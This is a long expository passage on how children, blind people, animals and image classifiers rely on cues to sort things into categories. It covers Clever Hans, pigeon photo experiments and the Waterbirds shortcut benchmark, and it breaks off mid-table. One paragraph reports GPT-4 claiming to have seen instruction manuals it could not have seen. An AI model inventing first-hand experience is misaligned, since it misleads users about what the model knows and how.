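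The two sets of ratings look similar, so nobody could tell from them that people think of odd numbers as an all-or-nothing category. This supports Rey's reply to the critics of the classical view. But typical features can affect judgements of membership as well as ratings. Gary Lupyan and others have found that educated adults, including those who can say exactly what a triangle is, are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one.

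"Grandmother" also has a definition, though picture books tend to show grandmothers with grey hair and glasses. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara Landau showed children and adults pictures of women, some of whom looked old, while others appeared with a grown-up daughter and the daughter's baby. She asked them to pick out the grandmother and explain their choice. According to Steele and Thomas's summary in *Navigating Family Ties*, five- and six-year-olds tended to choose the old woman and mention things like wrinkles, while children between seven and ten, and adults, were more likely to say that a grandmother is the mother of a parent.

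Landau also asked whether people who choose by looks think that looks are what make someone a grandmother, and found that often they don't. In every age group, some of those who had chosen by age explained their choice by saying that the woman had a grandchild. People who went by the family in the picture still preferred a grandmother who looked old. A six-year-old who points to the grey-haired woman "because she has grandchildren" is using the hair as a cue, as the farmer uses the grass. If the child says "because she's old", she may have only the concept OLD WOMAN, or she may just be mentioning what she can see.

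Steele and Thomas asked thirty children, mostly four or five years old, what a grandmother was. Thirteen said they didn't know, and none of the other seventeen gave an accurate definition. One child said that grandparents are old and use a stick to keep their balance. The child's parent then remarked that the child's own grandparents had no sticks and were nearly all healthy. So the child can't have been relying on that description when calling them grandparents.

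The 64 children in the full study did better on questions about their own families. Steele and Thomas asked each child to imagine that their mother was sad and needed a hug, and whether she would want it from her own mother or from the father's mother. They used the family's own names for the grandmothers, such as "Oma". Of 60 children, 42 chose the mother's mother, and when the question was about their father, 48 of 60 chose the father's mother. When a parent wanted to learn a skill that only the in-law had, about 70% or more chose the in-law, which suggests that the children were not just pairing people they had often seen together. They were less sure about who would share an ice-cream spoon with whom.

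A child could know that Oma is the one who comforts Mama without knowing that Oma is Mama's mother, and being a grandmother involves two parent-child links. Even so, these children clearly knew things about family ties that they couldn't put into a definition, so a poor definition is weak evidence that a child lacks the concept.

### A raccoon that looks like a skunk

In experiments Frank Keil published in 1989, the experimenter showed children a picture of a raccoon and told them that doctors had operated on it, dyeing its fur black, bleaching a white stripe down its back and putting a sac of smelly stuff inside it. Then the experimenter showed them a picture of the result, which looked like a skunk, and asked what it was. Other stories were about artefacts (things people make), such as a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder.

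Asplin repeated the experiment with new pictures and a stricter script, testing 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. An answer scored 1 if the person said the thing had changed into the other kind, 2 if they were unsure, and 3 if they said it was still the original kind. Asplin estimated the figures for Keil from Keil's graphs.

| Mean score | Age 5–6 | Age 7 | Age 9–10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
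| Keil: animals, plants and minerals | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.8 | not tested |
| Keil: artefacts | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | not tested |
| Asplin: familiar animals and plants | not tested | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| Asplin: artefacts | not tested | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.0 |

In both studies, older children were more likely to say that the raccoon was still a raccoon. They readily agreed that artefacts had changed, which seems right, since a coffeepot that now holds birdseed is a bird feeder. So they weren't just refusing to go along with the stories. The reasons people gave also changed with age. Asplin counted only one justification from the seven-year-olds that appealed to biology or to what was inside, compared with 24 from the ten-year-olds and 46 from the adults.

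But the two studies differ greatly in how often people said that the animal was still the original kind. Keil's ten-year-olds nearly always said so. In Asplin's study, the adults' mean of 1.6 would correspond to only 30% of answers saying so if nobody had been unsure. It seems doubtful that most psychology students believe plastic surgery turns raccoons into skunks.

Asplin suspects that the way Keil's interviews were conducted influenced the children's answers. Keil's interviewers knew what he expected to find, challenged the children's answers, and often told them what kind of babies the animal had. In the transcripts he published, they also tended to spend longer on the animals than on the artefacts. Asplin's interviewer didn't know the hypothesis and followed a fixed script. The challenges in Keil's study may have made the children think harder, or may have shown them which answer the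 adult wanted. We can't determine which by comparing these two studies.

People may also have understood the question differently. With a picture of a skunk on the table, "What kind of animal is it?" can sound like a request to name the picture. One adult in Asplin's study first said that a tarsier altered to look like a koala was a koala but, when asked why and given no new information, said it looked like a koala but was probably still a tarsier. Scores were higher at every age when the interviewer asked what kind of babies the animal would have. The mean for adults was 2.27, or about 64% of answers on the same assumption.

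Eight people, four of them adults, consistently said that the animal had changed but would have babies of the original kind. They may have been confused, or they may have known as much as everyone else about surgery and heredity but used "skunk" for anything that looks and smells like one. People can agree about the hidden facts and still disagree about what the word applies to, as with Cain's synthetic milk.

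Asplin also included animals and plants that the participants were unlikely to know, such as the hoatzin, a jungle bird whose young climb trees using claws on their wings. The interviewer described it in a few sentences, and then the doctors made it look like a goose. People's answers about the unfamiliar kinds hardly differed from their answers about raccoons and horses. For example, ten-year-olds averaged 1.79 for unfamiliar kinds and 1.73 for familiar ones on the question about babies. Nobody had taught the participants about altered hoatzins, so those who said it was still a hoatzin must have been applying something more general. Asplin thinks it is a rule with a variable in it, roughly that an animal's babies will belong to the same species as the animal, whatever that species is.

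This is good evidence against the suggestion that people only follow a list of exceptions, as the trainee might if his employer warned him about humps. It also fits Margolis's idea that people believe in something hidden behind the signs of a kind, though it fits a rule about ancestry equally well. The story always tells people about the surgery, so the experiment tests whether they rely on that information over what they see. It doesn't show that anyone would notice a disguised animal without help.

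*To Be or Not to Be* (2026), a newer study of transformed foods and other things, gives a much earlier age for the change. It reports that by the age of four, children emphasise internal properties more than external ones when they classify natural kinds, which Asplin's seven-year-olds almost never did. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since some of the evidence for the earlier age is from experiments in which children already know an animal's category and have to say what else is true of it.

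### How a shark breathes

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, showed four-year-olds sets of three pictures. One set had a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked more like the dolphin. The experimenter called them "fish", "dolphin" and "fish", told the child that the first fish stayed underwater to breathe while the dolphin popped above the water, and then asked how the other fish breathed.

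Nineteen children answered twenty questions like this, and they based their answers on the category 68% of the time. Another twenty children heard labels that agreed with the animals' looks, so that the shark was also called a "dolphin", and they gave the answer that matched both on 88% of questions. A third group saw only the last picture of each set and did no better than chance, which shows that the children didn't already know the answers. Twenty undergraduates, who got harder questions on topics such as birds' hearts, went by the category 86% of the time. The four-year-olds were less reliable than the adults, but none of them consistently went by looks.

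The experimenter told the children that the shark was a fish, so the experiment tests how they use that knowledge, not whether they can recognise a fish. The shark's appearance suggests one answer about how it breathes, and its category suggests another. A child who answers by category is treating the animal's appearance as a poor guide to how it lives.

A sensible reasoner wouldn't go by category for every property. In a later experiment, Gelman and Markman asked children about properties for which looks are the better guide, such as whether the shark weighed 20 pounds like the tropical fish or 100 pounds like the dolphin. The children chose by category 49% of the time. Of the 20 children, four consistently went by looks, as they should have, and four consistently went by category. The other twelve didn't seem to know which to use.

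Vladimir Sloutsky and his colleagues have a simpler explanation of the shark results. A four-year-old may treat the word "fish" as one more feature of the picture, so that two animals are similar if they share a name, just as they are if they are both grey. A child who gives names a lot of weight will then choose "underwater" without any idea that fish are a kind of thing.

Gelman and Markman had tried to rule this out by using different words for the same category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". Sixteen children answered eight questions each and still went by the category 63% of the time (about 81 of 128 answers). Another sixteen children, who only had to decide which coloured dot to put on a picture, chose the dot from the same category 57% of the time (about 73 of 128), though the category was irrelevant. The first figure was reliably above chance and the second was not, but the relevant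 comparison is between the two figures, and the difference is small.

In 2007 Sloutsky, Heidi Kloos and Anna Fisher taught four- and five-year-olds to sort made-up animals by a rule that conflicted with the animals' overall looks. The children learned to sort by the rule but went back to looks when guessing the animals' hidden properties. If that is typical, young children can sort by the right feature without expecting members of the category to have anything else in common, much as the trainee can with grass. *Perceptual to category transition* concludes that the existing evidence supports both sides and can't settle the dispute.

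Young children don't always judge by looks, however. Gelman and Markman describe an experiment in which Susan Carey showed children aged four to ten a mechanical monkey that banged cymbals. Although it looked very like a real monkey, all except one group of four-year-olds denied that it could breathe, eat or have babies. Children may first learn to distrust looks when telling living things from toys, and only later when telling fish from dolphins.

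### People who can't use the usual cue

In the experiments above, people could see the cue and had to decide how much it mattered. To find out whether recognition is necessary for having a concept, we need to study people who understand a category but can't recognise its members in the usual way.

On the sorting view that Fodor attacked, a colour-blind person may not have the concept RED. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, about 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European descent have this condition, and they confuse colours such as red and brown, or pink and grey. But they can name colours, and they associate them with much the same emotions as other people. They have learned how other people talk about colour, and they see the same traffic lights, where the lamp's position is as informative as its colour. A colour-blind man who calls a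 green jumper brown will usually take it back when corrected, rather than conclude that "brown" is his own word for whatever looks that way to him.

People with face blindness (prosopagnosia) have trouble telling people apart by their faces, and many rely on hair, gait or voice instead. These are proxy cues, and they can fail, for example when a friend gets a haircut. But someone who doesn't recognise his friend after her haircut realises who she is as soon as she speaks, so he had the concept of her all along. Faces are proxy cues too, since identical twins can look alike, so people with face blindness differ from others mainly in having less reliable cues. These cases suggest that having a concept doesn't require any particular way of recognising what it applies to, though it may still require some way of doing so.

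People blind from birth provide a better test, at least for colour. *Consensus Paper* describes a blind man who wants to match his shirt to his trousers but can't tell their colours by sight, touch or smell. Yet many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green. Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who already knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that one needs eyes to perceive it.

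In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Sophia Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects would have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half the objects, such as a fairy-tale book or fruit sweets, but not for the other half, such as an instruction manual or painkillers. Both blind and sighted participants gave more colours to the first half. The researchers then compared each person's answers with the average answers of a separate sighted group, using a correlation that is 1 when both rankings of the objects are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.72 for sighted people and 0.59 for blind people.

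A sighted participant explained that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful. A blind participant said that such books are for children, and that colours grab a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people work out what an object looks like from what its maker wanted it to do.

They gave the same questions to a version of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, that could take in only text. Its answers had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of blind people and the same with those of sighted people. In explaining an answer about instruction manuals, it wrote "Most I've seen usually have a base color". The model had never seen anything, so it can't have arrived at the answer that way. The researchers leave open whether it uses anything like a causal understanding of colour or only the statistics of a vast amount of text.

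That result is also a problem for the argument about blind people. If text contains enough information to answer these questions, the blind participants may have heard that fairy-tale books are colourful and thought of the reason afterwards. Questions about objects that nobody has ever described would be a better test, for the same reason that the hoatzin was.

*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups agreed that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, since a car works equally well in any colour. They also made similar inferences about invented objects. Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, thinks that blind people's understanding almost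 certainly comes from language. If so, people can learn how colour works from conversation and still not know the colours of quite a few things.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups. The groups largely agreed about animals' size, shape and texture, though *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. They disagreed most about colour, which surprised the researchers because sighted people find colour the easiest feature to describe. The researchers inferred that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, more than they learn it from descriptions.

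Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed a collection of subtitles and objected, in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, that ordinary language gives blind people little help with the typical colours of animals. Presumably speakers rarely mention that a crow is black. If so, the blind participants' mistakes about colour show only that they hear few useful descriptions, not that people fail to learn from descriptions.

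By Brandom's standard, someone blind from birth seems to have the concept RED, since they can reason about red things. A defender of recognitional concepts, such as Recanati, could reply that this is *a* concept of red but not the recognitional one that sighted people have. Some evidence suggests that the two groups store their knowledge of colour differently. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, visual cortex encodes the similarities between colours in sighted people, while regions connected with language encode them in blind people. In a study by Andrew Connolly and his colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they didn't use colour when sorting the items into groups.

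These differences may only mean that colour matters less to people who can't see it. Fodor would probably add that blind people can recognise red things by asking somebody or using a phone that announces colours, just as he told acids from bases with litmus paper. People blind from birth show that a person can have a concept without being able to use her own senses to recognise what falls under it. But if asking somebody or using a device counts as recognising, even their case doesn't show that she can have the concept with no way at all of recognising those things.

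## Experiments with animals

Experimenters can ask a child why she still calls a disguised raccoon a raccoon, but a pigeon can't explain its choices. Like a classifier, it learns from examples and feedback on whether it was right, and it responds only by pecking or not pecking. Researchers have therefore had to change the pictures, the rewards or the people in the room to find out which cues an animal uses.

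### What Clever Hans was watching

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, had a horse called Hans that seemed to read, count, do sums and know the calendar. Hans answered mostly by tapping his right forefoot. He also answered other people correctly when von Osten was away, so deliberate signalling seemed an unlikely explanation.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In some tests, the horse saw a card with a number that nobody else present could see. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. Pfungst then ran the same kinds of test with a questioner who knew the answer.

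| Correct answers | Questioner didn't know | Questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, so Pfungst put large blinders on him to test whether it was something he saw. Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. He also strained to see the questioner and, as far as Pfungst could tell, never looked at the objects he was meant to count.

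An earlier attempt to test Hans without sight had gone wrong because von Osten's blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen past them. He got 72% of those right, compared with 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly saw nothing. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight, which gives a combined score of about 53% and makes it look as though Hans could often answer correctly without seeing.

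The cue was a movement of the questioner's head, and Hans could still use it when the questioner's back was turned. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. If the jerk came early or late, his answer was off by one, which looked like an arithmetic mistake.

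Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 taps, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and got 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. This is very good evidence that Hans relied on the cue, because Pfungst could make him fail by removing it and could make him give any wrong answer Pfungst chose by supplying it at the wrong time.

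The tests leave open whether a horse could learn to count. Hans never needed to, because someone always cued him to stop. A classifier likewise doesn't need to learn about cows if every picture of one contains grass, and Boge mentions that "Clever Hans problem" is now a technical term for such failures.

### Pigeons and photographs of people

A pigeon tested alone in a box can't pick up cues by watching a questioner. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland put pigeons in front of a small screen and rewarded them with grain for pecking when a colour slide had a person in it. *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*, by Delius, Emmerton and colleagues, describes the procedure. The birds saw 80 slides, half of them with people, and after about 700 trials they were pecking more at the slides with people. When Herrnstein and Loveland switched to 80 slides that the birds had never seen, the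 birds immediately preferred the ones with people.

The people in the slides differed in age, clothing and posture, and some were far away or partly hidden. It is hard to think of a simple feature they all shared, and Herrnstein and Loveland found no difference in the slides' overall colours that would explain the results. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended this work, and pigeons have since learned to pick out trees, water, fish and one particular person.

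Herrnstein and Loveland suspected that the pigeons learned so quickly because they already had the concept of a person and only had to apply it to photographs. Dittrich and Adam (2010) found evidence against this. Being able to identify a real person didn't help their pigeons learn photographs of that person.

Delius and colleagues doubt that pigeons see photographs as pictures of things. Cameras and screens suit human eyes, and the ancestors of birds and mammals separated some 310 million years ago. According to their review, pigeons can roughly transfer what they learn between objects and pictures, but they usually fail when the task requires finer distinctions. They argue that, strictly, Herrnstein's experiments show only that some pigeons learned which pictures to peck for food.

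This calls for caution in interpreting both success and failure. A pigeon may sort the slides perfectly because it has learned about a kind of coloured pattern. It may also know people very well from years of being fed by them, yet fail the task because it does not see them in a photograph.

### Looking for the pigeons' cue

Sharon Greene tested whether the background mattered by adding a person to scenes where pecking had brought the pigeons no food. They mostly still treated these slides as unrewarded. When she removed the person from scenes where pecking had brought food, they kept pecking. They had apparently learned to respond to the backgrounds rather than to the person.

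The pigeons relied on the background partly because nothing in the training slides forced them to ignore it. In 1987, Edwards and Honig used matched pairs of slides showing the same scene with and without a person. This made the background useless as a cue, and according to Delius and colleagues, the pigeons learned to respond to the person.

Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber, at the University of Vienna, ran a more thorough search with four pigeons. Two got food for pecking at pictures with people, and the other two for pecking at pictures without people. All four learned 80 photographs over 12 sessions and then sorted new ones correctly more often than chance.

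The researchers then cut photographs into squares and shuffled them. Most of the birds could still sort the familiar photographs when they were cut into 256 pieces. Each piece had 64 pixels, while the middle of a face averaged about 560 pixels, so a recognisable face can hardly have remained. The birds mostly failed with new photographs shuffled in the same way.

Shuffling doesn't change the overall brightness of a picture or the amount of skin colour in it. If the birds had been using a general cue like these, they should have sorted the new pictures correctly too. Aust and Huber concluded that the birds had memorised tiny parts of the training photographs, such as a patch of a particular colour, and recognised those.

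But the birds had also learned something about people. In the last experiment, Aust and Huber pasted human figures onto backgrounds from the pictures without people. The two pigeons that got food for people pecked at these much as they did at ordinary pictures of people, even when the figure was new to them and the scene behind it took up more of the picture and had never brought them food. The two pigeons that got food for pictures without people responded about halfway between their usual responses to pictures with and without people.

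With only two birds in each group, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an animal can learn different things from the same photographs depending on which half of them brings food. Aust and Huber suggest that what to look for is easier to learn when it appears in the rewarded pictures.

So some pigeons rely on something in the human figure, but the experiment didn't identify what, and it could be quite simple. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) note that the head is important when pigeons sort pictures of people, and they think pigeons probably generally reduce a category to a few visual features. Fersen and Lea trained pigeons on photographs of buildings that differed in five ways, including the type of building, the distance and the weather. Only a few birds learned to use all five.

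Huber, in *Visual Categorization in Pigeons*, argues that none of this sorting requires concepts, because associative learning, in which features of a picture gradually become linked with food, is enough to explain it. Herbranson (2017) makes the milder point that when animals sort realistic photographs successfully, it isn't always clear what they have learned. Huber's argument shows that we don't need to credit the pigeons with the concept PERSON to explain their success. It doesn't show that they lack the concept, since people also learn by association and still have concepts.

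### Monkeys and the colour red

Monkeys are closer relatives of ours, so one might expect them to see more in a photograph. In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained seven capuchin monkeys on slides with and without people. After training on between 20 and 100 examples, all seven sorted new slides significantly better than chance at first sight. Three also did well on a different collection of slides, so the result didn't depend on a peculiarity of the original set.

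D'Amato and Van Sant called this strong evidence that the monkeys represented the concept of a person, but they came to doubt it after examining the slides that the monkeys got wrong. The monkeys seem to have been relying on the colour red. Pictures of people often contain some red from skin or clothes, so a slide with red but no person could fool the monkeys.

The correct answers did not reveal this, and neither did the second collection of slides, presumably because many of its pictures of people also contained red. Errors are more informative because they show which slides the animal's rule sorts differently from the experimenter's category, even if nobody designed the slides to separate the two.

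More recently, Zhang (2025) trained monkeys to sort pictures of objects in more than ten ways, such as animate from inanimate and mammals from other animals. In the first experiments, the photographs were grey and had no background, so the monkeys couldn't sort them by red patches or familiar scenery. The monkeys learned each rule within a few days from about 100 pictures, applied it to new ones, and tended to make errors consistent with people's judgements.

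These monkeys probably don't know that mammals feed their young on milk. Neural networks can sort such pictures by complex visual processing alone, and the monkeys may do the same. A commentary on the study, *Visual Categorization*, points out that learners can be equally accurate and still group things differently. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' choices were most like those of networks trained only on images, while people's were most like those of networks trained to match images with language.

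### Noticing one's own mistakes

Such experiments rule out cues only one at a time, so some philosophers have asked what, besides sorting, an animal should be able to do to count as having the concept.

Matthen, in *Visual Concepts*, describes a fairly weak test for *perceptual grasp*, which is less than having a concept in Fodor's sense. An animal passes if it keeps some trace of earlier encounters and uses it to guide what it does next. Pale skin burns in sunlight, but nobody would say that it senses ultraviolet. Scientists do say that a butterfly senses the difference between yellow and blue if it comes to prefer yellow dishes after finding sugar-water in them and plain water in blue ones. By this test the pigeons grasp some feature of the slides, but it could be just a patch of colour.

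Colin Allen proposed a stricter test in 1999. On his account, we can reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X if it meets three conditions:

1. it systematically tells some Xs from some things that aren't X;
2. it can detect some of its own errors in doing so;
3. it can learn to tell them apart better because it detects those errors.

The trained pigeons meet the first condition, at least for photographs of people. They also improve with training, but this doesn't satisfy the third condition, because Allen's test requires the bird to find out for itself that it was wrong. When a pigeon pecks at a photograph of a tree and gets no grain, the experimenter has in effect told it about the mistake.

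A researcher could test whether a bird detects its own errors by giving it a second look. The bird pecks at a blurred photograph, then sees a sharper version and can press another key to cancel its first answer before any food arrives. If it cancels wrong answers much more often than right ones, it is detecting errors. To test whether comparing and cancelling improves later answers, the researcher would show other birds the same pictures without that chance, then see which group does better with new blurred photographs. Both groups would need to get the same amount of food for the same pictures, or the food could explain the difference.

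Hans showed no sign of passing this test. When asked for the sum of 3 and 4, he tapped 14 times, and Pfungst reports nothing to suggest that the wrong answer bothered him.

A pigeon that cancelled its answers might still be relying on a cue. Suppose it pecks at anything red. If a brown post looks red in the blurred picture, the bird will cancel when the sharp picture shows that the post is brown, but it will have corrected a mistake about colour rather than about people. The sharp picture should therefore sometimes show a post that really is red, or a shop dummy whose hollow back is now visible. Only a bird that cancels in those cases is correcting itself about people. Even then, like the dog that sniffs the coat, it could have learned a second cue, unless its training didn't cover that kind of evidence.

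Donald Davidson would have said that the test is too weak. He thought that a creature can't have beliefs without the idea of being mistaken, and that only creatures with language have that idea. Allen requires an animal to detect particular errors, which it might do without any general idea of error. On Quilty-Dunn's view, an animal that failed the test could still have the concept, though passing would be no less impressive.

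### Two questions about the same objects

Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels proposed a different requirement in 2007, based on Irene Pepperberg's work with Alex, an African grey parrot who answered questions in English. According to Boge, Pepperberg asked him how objects were the same or different, for example in colour or shape. She also used objects he had never seen and colours new to the test.

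Suppose Pepperberg shows Alex a red triangle and a green triangle. If she asks what is different, he should say "colour", and if she asks what is the same, he should say "shape". The objects are the same for both questions, so no visual cue in them could produce both answers, and the task requires more than Brandom's imaginary parrot can do.

Newen and Bartels conclude that nobody can have just one concept. To have RED, an animal needs a "minimal semantic net", which must also include:

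- a concept of at least one contrasting colour, such as GREEN;
- concepts of at least two contrasting properties of another sort, such as ROUND and SQUARE.

To have concepts, an animal must be able to combine concepts of different sorts, but not contrasting ones. An animal with the concepts RED, GREEN, ROUND and SQUARE, for example, can represent things as red and round, red and square, green and round, or green and square, but not as both round and square. It must also be able to use the concepts when the things they apply to are absent. And the concepts must involve some abstraction, so putting everything with a beak into one group isn't enough for having the concept BIRD.

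Experimenters can test an animal this way by varying the colour and shape of objects independently, asking about each property, and holding back some combinations until the end. An animal that had only learned a response to each object would fail on the new combinations. Pigeons trained to peck at slides of people have only had to answer one question about each slide, so their training gives them no chance to pass this test.

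Alex's questioners could have influenced him, as von Osten influenced Hans. A slight nod probably couldn't tell a parrot to say "shape" rather than "colour", but a questioner who expects one of these words may be inclined to hear it. A careful experimenter would have someone who can't see the objects ask the question and someone who hasn't heard the question write down the answer.

Philosophers disagree more about the requirement itself. Fodor held that a thinker could have one concept without any particular others, so he would have rejected a minimal net. Camp's own requirements don't depend on questions about sameness. Her example, as Boge reports it, is an imaginary dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The dog seems to represent the other animals separately from the roles they can play, and an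 observer could learn this just by watching.

Newen and Bartels add that an animal meets their criteria if crediting it with these abilities is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour. The result therefore depends on what other explanations are available. Someone who shares Huber's view of pigeons could try to explain Alex's answers by association, and the result would then depend on how complicated that explanation had to become.

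Colour and shape are also unusually easy cases. Alex could see the redness of a red triangle, whereas nobody can see in a photograph what makes something a cow. His answers are good evidence that he had concepts of some sort, but they don't show how he would have dealt with a category he could recognise only by its signs. The trainee would also pass this test as easily as he passes Evans's and Camp's.

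### What transfer to new photographs rules out

Transfer does rule out the simplest explanation, that an animal has only memorised whole pictures and the right response to each. This is a real possibility with small training sets. In 1988 Anthony Wright and his colleagues trained pigeons to look at a picture and then peck at the matching one of two others. Delius and colleagues give the results:

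| Pictures used in training | Trials needed to reach 75% correct | Correct with new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | about 6,500 | 80% |
| 2 | about 1,200 | 55% |

Both groups reached the same standard in training, and the pigeons trained with only two pictures reached it much sooner. But those pigeons did little better than chance with new pictures, so they can't have learned to match in general.

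Transfer to new slides doesn't rule out a proxy cue, and neither does a good score on an i.i.d. test. Suppose 36 of 40 new slides with people contain something red, and so do 8 of 40 new slides without people. A monkey that goes only by red will classify 36 of the first group and 32 of the second correctly, or 85% overall.

Poor transfer is also hard to interpret. Chimpanzees that had learned to sort colour photographs didn't automatically sort black-and-white line drawings in the same way. They may have been relying on colour, or they may not have seen the drawings as pictures of the same things.

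Aust and Huber measured transfer in the Vienna pigeons by estimating the probability that a bird would peck more at a rewarded picture than at an unrewarded one, where 0.5 is chance. With new colour photographs, the average was 0.73 for the birds rewarded for pictures with people and 0.75 for the birds rewarded for pictures without people. These scores did not show the difference that appeared when the researchers pasted people onto the old backgrounds.

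## Experiments that set the cue against the category

Aust and Huber tested pigeons by pasting human figures onto scenes that had never been paired with food. Researchers test classifiers in much the same way, but with thousands of pictures. They choose a cue they suspect a classifier uses, then show a newly trained or existing classifier pictures in which that cue points to the wrong category.

Geirhos and colleagues describe two early results. Networks failed to recognise cows on a beach, and a network labelled a green hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep". The first result may only show that networks perform poorly on images with sand. The sheep label is harder to explain unless the network relied on the grass.

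### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a test called Waterbirds that researchers still use. They cut birds out of photographs that came with an exact outline of each bird, then pasted them onto pictures of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must label each bird as a "waterbird", such as a gull, pelican or mallard, or a "landbird", which covers all the others.

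In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. There are more landbirds than waterbirds, so the four groups differ greatly in size. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives their shares:

| Group | Share of the 4,795 training pictures | Background and bird |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | Agree |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | Agree |
| Landbird on water | 4% | Conflict |
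| Waterbird on land | 1% (56 pictures) | Conflict |

In the test set, half of the birds of each kind are on water and half on land, so there are enough conflict cases to measure. *Worst-group accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the one of the four groups where it does worst. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on this measure. Sagawa and colleagues also report an average that weights the groups by their shares of the training set, as an i.i.d. test would, and the same classifier would score 95% on that average.

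After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored only 60.0% on its worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, misclassifying 40% of them lowered the average by less than half a percentage point.

The network had classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It can't have done that from the background alone, though it may have memorised those pictures, as the Vienna pigeons memorised patches of theirs. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule would score.

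The background may not account for all of this. Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training set, so a network that labels ambiguous images "landbird" will also do badly with waterbirds on land. To isolate the effect of the background, we would have to compare the network's accuracy on waterbirds on land with its accuracy on waterbirds on water.

Sagawa and colleagues then used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains the network to reduce its loss on the group with the highest loss rather than its average loss. With early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, and average accuracy was 93.2%. But someone must label each training picture by group, which requires knowing about the cue in advance.

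### Waterbirds in 2026

The best recent results are higher. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) used CLIP and SigLIP 2, two networks trained to match pictures with text. They also tried a harder version of the test, in which the bird matches the background in *every* training picture.

| Worst-group accuracy | 95% match in training | 100% match in training |
|---|---|---|
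| ResNet-50, ordinary training (2019) | 60.0% | not tested |
| ResNet-50, group DRO (2019) | 86.0% | not tested |
| CLIP with a simple classifier on top (2026) | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| SigLIP 2 with a simple classifier on top (2026) | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| CLIP, Zaazou and Thomas's method (2026) | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2, Zaazou and Thomas's method (2026) | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Before training the network on the Waterbirds labels, they paste one bird onto many random backgrounds and average the network's internal representations of the resulting pictures, which largely cancels out the backgrounds. They then train the network to produce that average for the same bird on any background. Networks trained on the same composite pictures with ordinary labels reached only 71.4% (CLIP) and 76.8% (SigLIP 2) on the harder version, so the varied backgrounds alone don't explain the gain. The simpler remedy of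 retraining only the last layer does about as well as their method on the 95% version.

When every training picture shows a bird against its matching background, the labels fit the backgrounds as well as they fit the birds, which is the same problem as with Dretske's pupil. Zaazou and Thomas avoid this problem by making the background useless as a cue in advance, as Edwards and Honig did for pigeons. Their 92% result is good evidence that the classifier no longer relies on the background, but it doesn't show that the network learned unaided that "waterbird" was about the bird.

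The method also raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten percentage points on natural photographs of birds in usual and unusual places. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that it works only if the cue is separate from the object in the picture, so it would not help with a cue that was part of the bird.

Adding more conflict cases to the training set does not always help, because the gain also depends on how difficult the chosen pictures are. *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports an experiment on choosing a small training set from the Waterbirds pictures. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and selection with a larger share of conflict cases gave 63.7%. With the shares of the four groups held at that level, choosing easy pictures gave 64.0%, but choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, about the same as random selection.

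### How much one photograph is worth

We can calculate how strongly a cue-conflict case should change our minds. Suppose one hypothesis is that a classifier's answer follows the category 95% of the time, and another is that it follows the background 95% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

| Picture and answer | Probability if it follows the category | Probability if it follows the background | Ratio |
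|---|---|---|---|
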